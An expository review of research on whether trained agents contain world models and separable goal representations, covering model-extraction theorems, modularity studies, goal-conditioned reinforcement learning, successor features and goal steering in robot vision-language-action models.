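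The goals in the main proof are close to direct questions about P. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that after the first move an agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible. It only has to work out which result is more likely. The theorem is therefore less informative about skilled action than it first appears. It would not apply to an agent that was excellent at fetching objects and avoiding obstacles but poor at predicting how often a move will succeed.

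Cifuentes shows that the goals can be much simpler. With fifty tries, the original kind of goal covers every possible sequence of successes and failures, of which there are about 10¹⁵. Cifuentes's version has the agent choose between only two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. If P is 0.3, one success has a 30% chance, three failures in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. These two choices are enough to infer that P is between 0.276 and 0.318.

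The same paper extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below 0.5. The method requires this limit because an agent that picks an option by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real state and an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the extension might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly, since random wandering would no longer be good enough.

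### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The researchers then gave them either-or goals similar to Cifuentes's and estimated P from their first moves. The average error, over ten agents for each amount of experience, was:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
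|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, which had seen each combination of state and action only about five times. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still worked because they did well on average.

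The experiment is weaker evidence about how agents learn, because the researchers built the agents to estimate P from experience and to choose their actions using that estimate. The results show that researchers can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model.

### Recovering a model from an agent's values

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned without a built-in model. It used the values the agents had learned for each action, rather than observations of their choices.

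The values for a single goal usually fit several different worlds, a problem that researchers call value equivalence. Suppose the ten-by-ten maze has no inner walls and the goal is in the bottom-left corner. If each move of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, all four squares that are three moves from the goal are worth 0.729. The value of a move shows how far its destination is from the goal, but not which square it is. The 100 squares have only 19 different distances between them. (Value equivalence is also why MuZero's learned model can merge squares that lead to the same rewards.)

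A second goal in the bottom-right corner removes the ambiguity, because no two squares have the same pair of distances to these corners. A second goal in the top-right corner would add no information, since the distances to opposite corners always add up to 18. So it matters which goals the agent learns as well as how many.

If moves have random results, the value of a move is an average over its possible destinations:

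Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

Here R and V are the reward and value for goal g. Each goal gives a different equation for the same unknown probabilities. Solving for P generally takes as many suitable goals as there are states, which is 100 in the maze. If a move can lead only to the four neighbouring squares or back to the same one, four goals are usually enough, because the five probabilities add up to 1. Letcher and colleagues prove that varying the discount γ or the policy cannot generally make up for having only one goal.

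Their method, called P-learning, reverses the usual procedure. It keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts an estimate of P until the equation holds as closely as possible. They then train new policies inside the estimated world, for goals the original agent never had. They tried this in three versions of FourRooms, a grid with 68 open squares:

| Version | Effect of a move | Training goals | Performance on new goals |
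|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always goes in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes in the chosen direction half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Normal, except that four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results partly reflect help from the researchers. In the deterministic version, they added a random penalty to every square, which removes the ties that make one goal ambiguous. In the windy version, they built into the method the fact that moves lead only to neighbouring squares or leave the agent where it is. The teleporting result is more surprising, because the theorem would guarantee success only with 68 goals.

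The method also worked on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints and a continuous range of states. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the arm's tip to four positions, using 42 network sizes and ten agents of each size. For one of the best-performing sizes, the learned values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57 (0 is perfect), but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Part of this accuracy may come from the extraction method, which starts by assuming that the arm barely moves between steps. But that assumption alone would not help with planning, and policies trained in the extracted model were nearly optimal at new tasks, including reaching a particular joint speed. Across the 42 sizes, networks that did better on their training goals almost always gave more accurate models (the rank correlation between performance and model error was −0.98).

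In the MountainCar task, a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. One agent learned to reach four positions and another learned to reach four speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real physics. This fits the idea that agents can learn much the same thing about the world while pursuing different goals, but the extraction method could also have made the models similar by introducing the same errors into both.

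### Encoding a model and using one

Letcher and colleagues extracted P from the original agents, supplied new goals and ran a planning procedure to find policies for those goals. The agents did not pursue the new goals themselves. In effect, the researchers used information from the original agent to build a factored one. The experiments don't show that the original networks stored P in one place or used it to plan.

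Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or any other particular purpose.

The slippery square shows how large the difference can be. An agent could store its choices for the eleven values of k as a list of three "down"s followed by eight "up"s. The list encodes that P is about 0.3, but none of its entries is a probability, and the agent reads only the entry for the current k. As with the table agent, a change in the maze could require correcting many entries instead of one stored fact.

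The theorems show that a broadly competent agent has information about P, and the compression argument gives a reason for the agent to store that information once instead of spreading it over many such lists. To find out whether a particular network stores it once, researchers need to change the network's activations or weights, as they have done with networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

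The theorems also don't show that an agent stores an objective. Both assume the goals are already known, and usually that the agent receives them as an input, as in goal-conditioned training. Richens and colleagues describe three calculations. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and their theorem infers a model from a policy and a goal. An observer can do the last two even if the agent has no separate parts for its policy, model and goal. Their theorem is still more informative than the expected utility theorem in one respect, because the model it recovers has to match the real environment.

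Even a perfect P can leave out useful knowledge. If two things in the environment always change together, P may not show which causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can perform perfectly on new goals without knowing the direction of causation, but would need to know it to adapt to some changes in the environment.

### Networks with patchy models

Networks can also perform very well on one task without learning a coherent model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

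The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they found a different and nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. The test is harder than it looks, because a planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so that mass is hard to infer from the orbit. But distance can be calculated directly from the positions, and three of the five formulas didn't include it.

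Vafa and colleagues also developed a general test for incoherent models. They assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each state of a known environment, train the network on a few examples and see how it labels the rest. In the maze, two routes that end at the same square should get the same label, and routes that end at different squares should often get different ones.

The researchers applied this test to networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. About 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. Yet the transformer labelled matching positions no more consistently than an untrained network (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and was worse at telling different positions apart (0.62 against 0.84). When the researchers trained Mamba, a different kind of network, to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right set of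 legal moves. They concluded that it often recovered just enough of the board to work out which moves were legal.

These results are compatible with the finding that linear probes can read the Othello board from a network's activations. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network readily relies on the board when learning something new, and a network can encode the board without readily relying on it. The results are also compatible with the theorems, because these networks learned only to predict the next item in a sequence. An Othello network receives every earlier move as input for each prediction, so it never has to plan for several different goals from the same position.

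The completeness of a network's world model seems to depend partly on how many different things the network is trained to predict. Vakalis (2026) tested this in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, using a network based on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a world model. Its input images contained four hidden quantities that mattered to the task, along with a much more prominent distraction. When the network had to predict a single number that depended on these quantities, a probe of its internal state explained only 10% of their variation. When it had to predict all four, the probe explained 76.5%. With one to four independent targets, the network stored as many independent pieces of information as it had targets. Similarly, in Letcher and colleagues' work, each suitable new goal rules out more of the possible worlds.

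In another environment, Vakalis found that a network trained to predict the next token did not store a statistical pattern from its data, probably because tracking it would have improved the training score by only about 0.3%. The network learned the pattern once Vakalis added a separate target for it. This analysis was exploratory and covered only one environment.

Networks can also learn things that their goals don't require. When the hidden quantities were clearly visible in each image, training the network to reproduce the images was enough to make it store them, whatever else it had to predict. Language models learn to predict text on nearly every subject, so they may pick up a great deal of knowledge this way. But Vakalis also notes that a network can store a quantity correctly and still be wrong about how it will change. A probe could detect the current state in such a network, but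 the network would lack what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

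## When training produces separate modules

A network could contain a complete model of its environment and still store its habits and goals in the same weights. In a factored agent, the model is a module. It does one job, researchers can change it with little effect on other jobs, and the network reuses it wherever that job arises. Most research on how modules form is about skills and facts, but it gives some idea of when a goal might also become separate.

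### Wiring and function

One way to measure modularity is to look for groups of neurons that connect mostly to each other. A common measure, Q, is the share of connections that stay within a group minus the share expected in a randomly wired network. For two groups of equal size, the expected share is half, so Q runs from 0 to 0.5.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a related measure on image classifiers. They divided each network into 12 clusters, calculated the fraction of each cluster's connection weight that leads outside it, and added up the fractions. Twelve disconnected clusters would score 0, and 12 equal clusters in a randomly wired network would score about 11. Because any uneven set of weights produces some clustering, they also compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled. Six networks trained on ImageNet, a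 large photograph collection, were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Networks trained on smaller images typically were not, unless training included both dropout (switching off random neurons) and pruning (deleting weak connections).

The other way is to remove part of a network and see what it can no longer do. The results may not match the wiring, as Béna and Goodman (2025) found in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They built networks from two groups of 25 neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group therefore only had to send the other one bit, indicating whether its own digit was odd.

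If a tenth of the possible connections between the groups exist, 91% of all connections are internal and Q is 0.41, close to the maximum. Yet at this level the groups were only weakly specialised, and both carried information about both digits. That tenth is about 62 connections in each direction, plenty for passing on a whole digit. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost all the connections between the groups were gone. It also required digits that varied separately and a shortage of neurons or connections.

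Conversely, two functions can use the same neurons but different weights, in which case sorting neurons into clusters would not separate them.

### Evolution with changing goals and costly connections

Organisms are modular, as John Wentworth pointed out, but simulated evolution usually doesn't produce modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a simulation that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many ways to connect two modules that at least one connection almost always improves performance.

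In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that circuits can evolve modules when their goal keeps changing between different combinations of the same subproblems. For example, a circuit might first have to report whether exactly one input is on in each of two pairs, and later whether this is true of at least one pair. Circuits that evolved under changing goals became modular and adapted faster than the less modular circuits that evolved under a fixed goal. But *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and not in every type of network.

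Modules can also evolve when goals don't change. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, one set of genes has to produce new patterns of activity while keeping the old ones, and modules stop the patterns from interfering with each other. This more closely resembles a neural network that has to perform many tasks with one set of weights.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012) tested whether networks might evolve modules simply because modules save on wiring. They evolved small networks whose input was eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and whose task was to detect whether each side contained an object. The task stayed the same for 25,000 generations. In one set of 50 trials, selection rewarded only correct answers, and in another it also penalised long connections a quarter of the time. The researchers then took networks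 that answered perfectly and changed the task to detecting whether either side contained an object.

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials that put left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Median score | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

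Networks with and without modules can both solve the task perfectly, so selecting for correct answers alone doesn't favour the modular ones. The penalty also raised the modularity score Q, though by less, on a task with no separate subproblems, so it can group connections into clusters even when the clusters have no separate jobs to do.

Changing "both" to "either" is a little like changing an agent's goal while keeping its knowledge. A modular network can keep its two object detectors and alter only the part that combines their outputs. But the network had to evolve further to make this change, whereas the goal in a goal slot could be changed immediately.

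Penalties can also produce modules in trained networks, given enough data. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of separate dimensions in the task. If each extra dimension doubled the number of examples needed, going from 5 dimensions to 25 would multiply it by about a million.

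### Do trained networks reuse a module?

The compression argument assumes that a network will learn one method in training and use it wherever it applies. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this with addition, a very small method. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that kept only the weights needed for a chosen subtask.

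When a network was told whether to add or multiply two numbers, it specialised, using partly different weights for each operation. To test for reuse, the researchers trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A single adder could have computed both sums.

The networks learned addition separately for each sum. With only the weights for the first sum, they got that sum right every time but got the second right 1% of the time, no better than guessing. With those weights deleted instead, a simple feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, and a recurrent network got it right every time.

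Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To share an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send the answers to different outputs. Learning a second adder seems to be easier. In another experiment, networks learned a series of image tasks that could have shared most of their processing, but the tasks shared little until the networks ran out of free weights. A planner is much bigger than an adder, so duplicating it would take more weights. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that training finds the shortest solution.

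*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found much more reuse. The networks learned 15 tasks, such as remembering a direction and later responding towards it or away from it. Several tasks used the same ring of stable states, each storing a different direction. This ring is a dynamical motif, the paper's term for a reusable pattern. Silencing a cluster of neurons harmed the tasks that needed its motif and left others unaffected. Networks nearly ten times larger still shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons can't fully explain the sharing.

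The difference may be due to routing. All 15 tasks used the same inputs and outputs, plus a signal that identified the task, whereas each sum in the addition experiment had its own inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues also found that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the computations were. This is somewhat encouraging for the reuse of skills in language models, because they receive and produce everything as text. But a transformer may still need several copies of a skill, because each layer has its own weights.

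Driscoll and colleagues also found that the motifs corresponded to particular neurons only when activations could not be negative. Networks without this restriction still shared motifs, but the motifs were spread across neurons. A search for specialised neurons could therefore miss a shared computation.

### When two variables get separate neurons

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when it is efficient to give each variable its own neurons. They assume that activity can't be negative and that both activity and large weights are penalized.

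Suppose a network has to represent two quantities, x and y. Each varies between −1 and 1 and averages 0, and the two are uncorrelated. One neuron could carry a mixture of them:

z = x + y + b

The constant b must be large enough to keep z from going below 0. Alternatively, one neuron could carry x + 1 and another y + 1. The penalty on a neuron is its average squared activity. The variation in x and y adds the same amount to the penalty in both designs, so the designs differ only in what the constants add. That is 1² + 1² = 2 for the separate neurons and b² for the mixed one.

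If x and y are sometimes both −1, b has to be 2 and the mixed neuron costs 4, so separate neurons are cheaper. But if x + y never falls below −1, b can be 1, and the mixed neuron costs only 1. The two designs cost the same when the lowest value of x + y is −√2, or about −1.41. (A single mixed neuron isn't enough to recover both quantities, so a network would need others too, but the full theorem covers all of them together.)

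We can picture the theorem by plotting each pair of values that occurs as a point in a square and stretching a rubber band around the points. In this example, the most efficient network keeps x and y completely separate exactly when the band encloses a circle of radius 1. A missing corner can therefore prevent complete separation, while gaps in the middle of the square have no effect. If x and y are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse, and the network can still keep them separate as long as the extreme combinations occur.

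Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in more complicated networks than the theorem covers. Removing corners from the training data caused more mixing than adding an equivalent amount of correlation. The penalties were essential, because without them the network in one of these tasks mixed even independent variables.

One of their applications comes close to separating a goal from a map. In one experiment on animals, rewards appeared in the same few places throughout the day, and brain cells that normally track position began to respond to reward as well. In another, the animals also spent time looking for randomly placed rewards, and the cells continued to track position alone. The researchers reproduced this by training networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward. The networks used separate neurons for position and displacement unless the reward was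 in one of two fixed places in every room. Placing rewards randomly in only some of the rooms was enough to keep the neurons separate, although the theory predicts that a network allowed to make small errors will ignore very rare combinations of position and displacement.

The theory could help explain why edits to the maze network worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. The cheese was always near that corner during training, so many combinations of the network's position and the cheese's position never occurred, and there was less reason to represent the two separately. Nobody has shown that the theory applies to this network.

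### Factored knowledge and specialised experts

Transformers can keep facts separate without giving them separate neurons. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences made by five hidden processes. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the researchers combined the five symbols into a single token, so nothing in the data marked which part came from which process.

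Each of the five processes has three basic states, so tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Tracking the processes separately takes only 2 dimensions each, or 10 in total. After training, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, and each process had its own set of directions, nearly perpendicular to those of the others. This happened even in networks with 480 dimensions available, and without any penalty on large weights.

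The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that a network could no longer track the five processes separately without losing information. The networks still began with about 10 dimensions, and added more later when there was a lot of noise. Shai and colleagues argue that the largest language models are under extreme pressure to divide up their knowledge like this, because the number of dimensions it saves grows exponentially with the number of parts. That is plausible, but their experiments used only small networks and artificial data.

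Developers build some divisions into mixture-of-experts language models. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for specialised neurons in six such models. For each subject, such as medicine or code, they picked out the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while texts on different subjects shared 15–24%. But the specialised neurons were spread over experts that also served other subjects. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) similarly finds that experts tend to perform narrow operations instead of covering whole subjects. As in Béna and Goodman's networks, the built-in boundaries don't match the divisions in function very well.

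*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cleaner divisions by function. The researchers identified the neurons that mattered for each of 46 tasks in six language models, then disabled those neurons and tested the models on the other tasks. Disabling neurons for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other areas. The models made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason. When neurons for physical reasoning were disabled, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

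It is still unclear why these divisions form. One theory is that they keep different computations from interfering with each other. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) tracked the divisions from the earliest steps of training and found that they departed from the network's initial structure only in areas where the model was improving.

The modules in these studies correspond to skills and subjects, such as grammar or code. None corresponds to a goal, but this is weak evidence that the networks have no goal module, because the researchers looked for neurons that mattered more for some tasks than for others. This method would have missed an objective that affected every task equally.

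### Would the same conditions separate an objective?

Language models train on a wide variety of tasks that have many parts in common. Training usually mixes these tasks, whereas Kashtan and Alon periodically switched the goal. But Driscoll and colleagues also mixed tasks and still found reuse across them.

Ordinary training is a weaker match for the penalties that favour modules. Developers often penalise large weights, but this isn't the same as penalising the number or length of connections, and it had mixed effects on clustering in Filan and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary language models also have many activations that can be negative, and their training doesn't usually penalise activity. If goals and knowledge do separate in these models, they may well occupy different directions in activation space rather than different neurons.

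The stage of training probably affects whether goals and situations occur in enough combinations. Pretraining text describes people pursuing many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. Reinforcement learning can be much narrower, for example if a model's only task in software projects is to fix bugs.

Actions also complicate separation because they link goals to knowledge. Suppose a network has to predict an agent's moves in the maze without being given the position of the agent or its goal. If there are no inner walls and the agent moves left, the goal must be somewhere to its left. An agent near the left edge must then have a goal even nearer to that edge, so the network's estimate of the goal's position depends on its estimate of the agent's position. Tracking the two separately would lose this information. An agent that is given its own position and goal doesn't have this problem.

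These conditions give some reason to expect a network to separately represent a goal that varies, such as the square an agent has to reach in a given episode. They give much less reason to expect this for an objective that stays the same throughout training. If the goal is always the same square, the network doesn't need to represent it as a variable and can build it into all of its learned behavior. The same could be true of a lasting tendency to help users or to seek reward.

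A language model might still develop a separate objective in two stages. It could first learn to represent the varied aims of the people in its training text, and later training could make one of those aims the model's own. The part of the network that had represented many different goals would then hold the final objective.

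## Whether training on many goals yields a separable goal input

The most direct way to make a network represent many goals is to supply the goal as an input. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, each training episode has its own goal, which the network receives along with its observations and which determines the reward. In the ten-by-ten maze, an agent that ignores the goal input can do no better than search the maze until it happens to reach the right square, so training strongly favours agents that use the goal input.

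### Values for any goal

A universal value function, V(s, g), takes the goal g as an input as well as the state s. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, describe an efficient way to learn one:

1. Estimate the values of many combinations of state and goal, and arrange them in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal.
2. Find a short list of numbers for each state and another for each goal, so that combining the two lists gives roughly the value in the table.
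3. Train a network to produce these lists from descriptions of the state and the goal.

The table for the maze has 10,000 values, one for each combination of 100 squares and 100 goals. If a list of ten numbers is enough to describe each square and each goal, the lists need only 2,000 numbers, and a new goal adds ten numbers instead of a column of 100. Schaul and colleagues found that their networks could generalise to goals they had not been trained on. But Borsa, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2019) that this relies on the network interpolating between goal descriptions, so it should work best for goals similar to those in training.

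A universal value function separates the goal from everything else, but it doesn't separate the world model from the planner. Each value is the stored result of planning a route. A new wall could make thousands of these values wrong, and the agent has no separate map to correct. An observer may still be able to work out the map from the values, as Letcher and colleagues did.

### Learning from failed attempts

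In goal-conditioned training, an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal may almost never reach it at first, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay, which addresses this problem by treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another.

Suppose the maze agent's goal is the top-right corner, but after 20 moves the agent is somewhere in the middle. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the agent learns nothing from this attempt if it gets a reward of −1 at every step. Hindsight relabelling replaces the corner with a square that the agent did reach and recalculates the reward, so the attempt becomes an example of how to get to that square. *GCHR* (2025) describes a version in which the new goal for each move can be any position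 the agent reached later in the attempt. A 20-move attempt contains 210 pairs of a move and a later position, and each can serve as a training example.

*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) notes that relabelling creates a curriculum. At first, the new goals are ones that random movement can reach, and they get closer to the intended goals as the agent improves. The agent therefore rarely learns about distant goals early on. The theory of Dorrell and colleagues suggests that a network needs to see extreme combinations of position and goal before it represents position and goal separately. Relabelling might not supply those combinations until late in training.

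### Successor features

Successor features make the goal easier to see, because they reduce it to a short list of weights. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced them as a generalisation of the successor representation, which records how often an agent can expect to visit each square. Instead of squares, the agent keeps track of features φ, such as how many tokens of each colour it collects at each step. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

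r = φ · w

The successor features ψ(s, a) are the totals of each feature that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, with later steps counting for less. Since the weights are the same at every step, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose the features count red and blue tokens. At a junction, the agent expects three red tokens and no blue ones if it goes left, so ψ(left) = (3, 0). If it goes right, it expects one red and two blue, so ψ(right) = (1, 2). Changing the weights is enough to change its choice:

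| Weights (red, blue) | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): collect red | 3 | 1 | Left |
| (0, 1): collect blue | 0 | 2 | Right |
| (−1, 0): avoid red | −3 | −1 | Right |
| (1, 1): collect both | 3 | 3 | Either |

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes the weights as preferences for the features and says that successor features decouple the reward from the environment's dynamics. But the decoupling is incomplete, because ψ, like the successor representation, depends on the policy as well as the environment. Suppose the left passage leads to a fork, with three red tokens one way and five blue tokens the other. An agent that has always collected red takes the red branch, so ψ(left) doesn't include the five blue tokens. When its weights change to (0, 1), the agent goes right for two blue tokens, although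 it could get five by going left.

One solution is to store several policies, each with its own successor features, and to judge each action by whichever policy gives it the highest value. If a second policy collects blue, its ψ(left) is (0, 5). Going left is then worth 5 under the new weights, so the agent chooses correctly. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the general guarantee that the combined policy does at least as well as every stored one. The combined policy may still do badly if no stored policy suits the new goal. The weights also can't express a goal that involves something the features leave out, such as green tokens.

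### Goal inputs and standing preferences

These methods produce agents that people can redirect by changing an input. But the designers chose to have that input, so its existence is not evidence that a network would develop a goal slot without one. Learning to use a goal that arrives in a labelled place is much easier than learning to find the goal in a scene, represent it separately and plan from it. (Researchers have studied agents with no goal input too, and those are a better test of what networks develop by themselves.)

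A goal input also doesn't prevent a network from having other preferences. Suppose the maze agent loses a point whenever it steps on a red square, whatever its goal. After training, it will go around red squares whichever destination its goal input specifies. Researchers who varied only the destination might wrongly conclude that the input controlled everything the agent pursued. Similarly, a language model can have preferences that its prompt doesn't control.

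Leaving the goal input empty can reveal some of these other tendencies. If the input alone determined what an agent pursued, the agent should then pursue no particular goal.

### Robots that follow written instructions

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) ran this test on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It compared how often the models completed tasks with the correct instruction and with no instruction. In one set of simulated tasks, the scene usually gives good clues about what to do, while in another the same scene allows several goals.

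| Model | Clear scene, correct instruction | Clear scene, no instruction | Ambiguous scene, correct instruction | Ambiguous scene, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |

The models relied on the instruction mainly when they needed it. OpenVLA-OFT hardly used it in clear scenes, presumably because the images had been enough to identify the task in training. An exception was a fifth model, SmolVLA, which never succeeded in the clear scenes without an instruction. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. These defaults look more like habits than aims, but they show that the instruction alone doesn't determine what the robots do.

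Grant and colleagues also looked for the goal inside π0.5, which has one part that processes images and text and another, the action expert, that generates movements. A classifier using the action expert's last layer was 72% accurate at identifying which of four tasks the robot was doing, compared with about 25% for guessing. The researchers picked the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished the tasks. While the robot did one task, they replaced the values in those dimensions with values from another task.

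The robot still completed its original task every time for three of the five pairs of tasks. It did so 67% of the time for a fourth pair, in which both tasks involved opening something. The paper gives no figure for the fifth. When the researchers replaced all 1,024 dimensions, success fell to 0% for four of the five pairs.

The 100% means that the robot carried on with its own task despite receiving goal information from another, not that its goal was successfully controlled. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the layer keeps the identity of the goal separate from the execution of movements, but say it does not show direct causal control over which goal the model selects. Even the claim of separation seems doubtful, because replacing 15 dimensions that encode movement had much the same effect. If the robot can move correctly with the wrong movement information, the layer may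 just tolerate small changes of any kind.

A different edit did supply a goal. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and changed activations in the part of π0.5 that processes images and text. They added a single direction, calculated from the difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler:

| Condition | Chosen task completed |
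|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, with the task's direction added | 113 of 150 |
| Filler alone | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, with a random direction added | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, with another task's direction added | 2 of 150 |

The edit worked at an early layer, after attempts at two later layers had failed. Similar edits worked on three of the other four models, though not all of them stored the goal as a single direction. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, text and actions in one stack of layers.

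This is much better evidence that the goal has an editable representation. But the researchers calculated each edit from successful attempts at the same task in the same scene, and they didn't test whether the edit could override a competing instruction. An agent that stored a separate table for each task and switched between them would pass the same test. Grant and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that an instruction for an untrained task reduced success to about 0%, which suggests that these robots are closer to such an agent than to a planner.

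The robots' skills also seem tied to particular places. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them while the model faced a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, its movements matched the recorded task more closely than the one it had been told to do. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the researchers overwrote the last two layers before the output, which left the rest of the network little chance to correct the movement. The result was similar with a physical arm. When they moved the object 10–15 cm after making the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, whereas without the inserted activations it went to the object.

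### New goals with old knowledge

A system whose goal input accepts any goal can still fail because its knowledge depends on the goal it trained with. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests this using learned world models and a separate planner. In each of 30 rounds, the planner uses the world model to predict where 300 sequences of actions lead, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, and generates similar sequences for the next round. The goal is a target state, so the researchers can change it without changing anything else.

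They trained the world models on recordings of experts doing one of four basic tasks, then gave the planner goals from eight new tasks. The positions, angles and actions in the new tasks each fell within the range of the training data, but in unusual combinations. For example, in the basic task Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In the new task Avoid-T, it only has to reach a corner without touching the block.

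| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | Transformer given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (the training task) | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| Avoid-T | 27% | 85% | 100% |
| Stack-T: lay the block across the target to form a plus sign | 46% | 32% | 71% |
| Anti-goal: push the block away from the target to a corner | 57% | 51% | 81% |

LeWorldModel, which learns from images, did much worse on Avoid-T than on Push-T, the harder task it was trained for. Nam and colleagues suggest that it had partly learned to predict what the expert would do instead of what each action does. Experts in Push-T almost always approach the block when they are far from it, so a model can predict the next position well in those cases by ignoring the input action and predicting that the agent will approach the block.

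The maze shows why ordinary training might not correct this. Suppose every recording shows the agent moving right from a certain square. A model that predicts "one square to the right" whichever of the four moves the agent makes has no errors on the recordings. If the goal is to the left, a planner using this model will find no way to get there. Relabelling the recordings with other goals wouldn't help, because the moves would stay the same.

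To check for this problem, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed and varied the action given to the model. Its predictions changed less in regions where the experts' behaviour was most uniform. This fits the explanation, though it doesn't prove that the predictions there were wrong. The success of the Sensorimotor World Model on Avoid-T also fits. That model has nearly the same design as LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to work out which action led from one state to the next.

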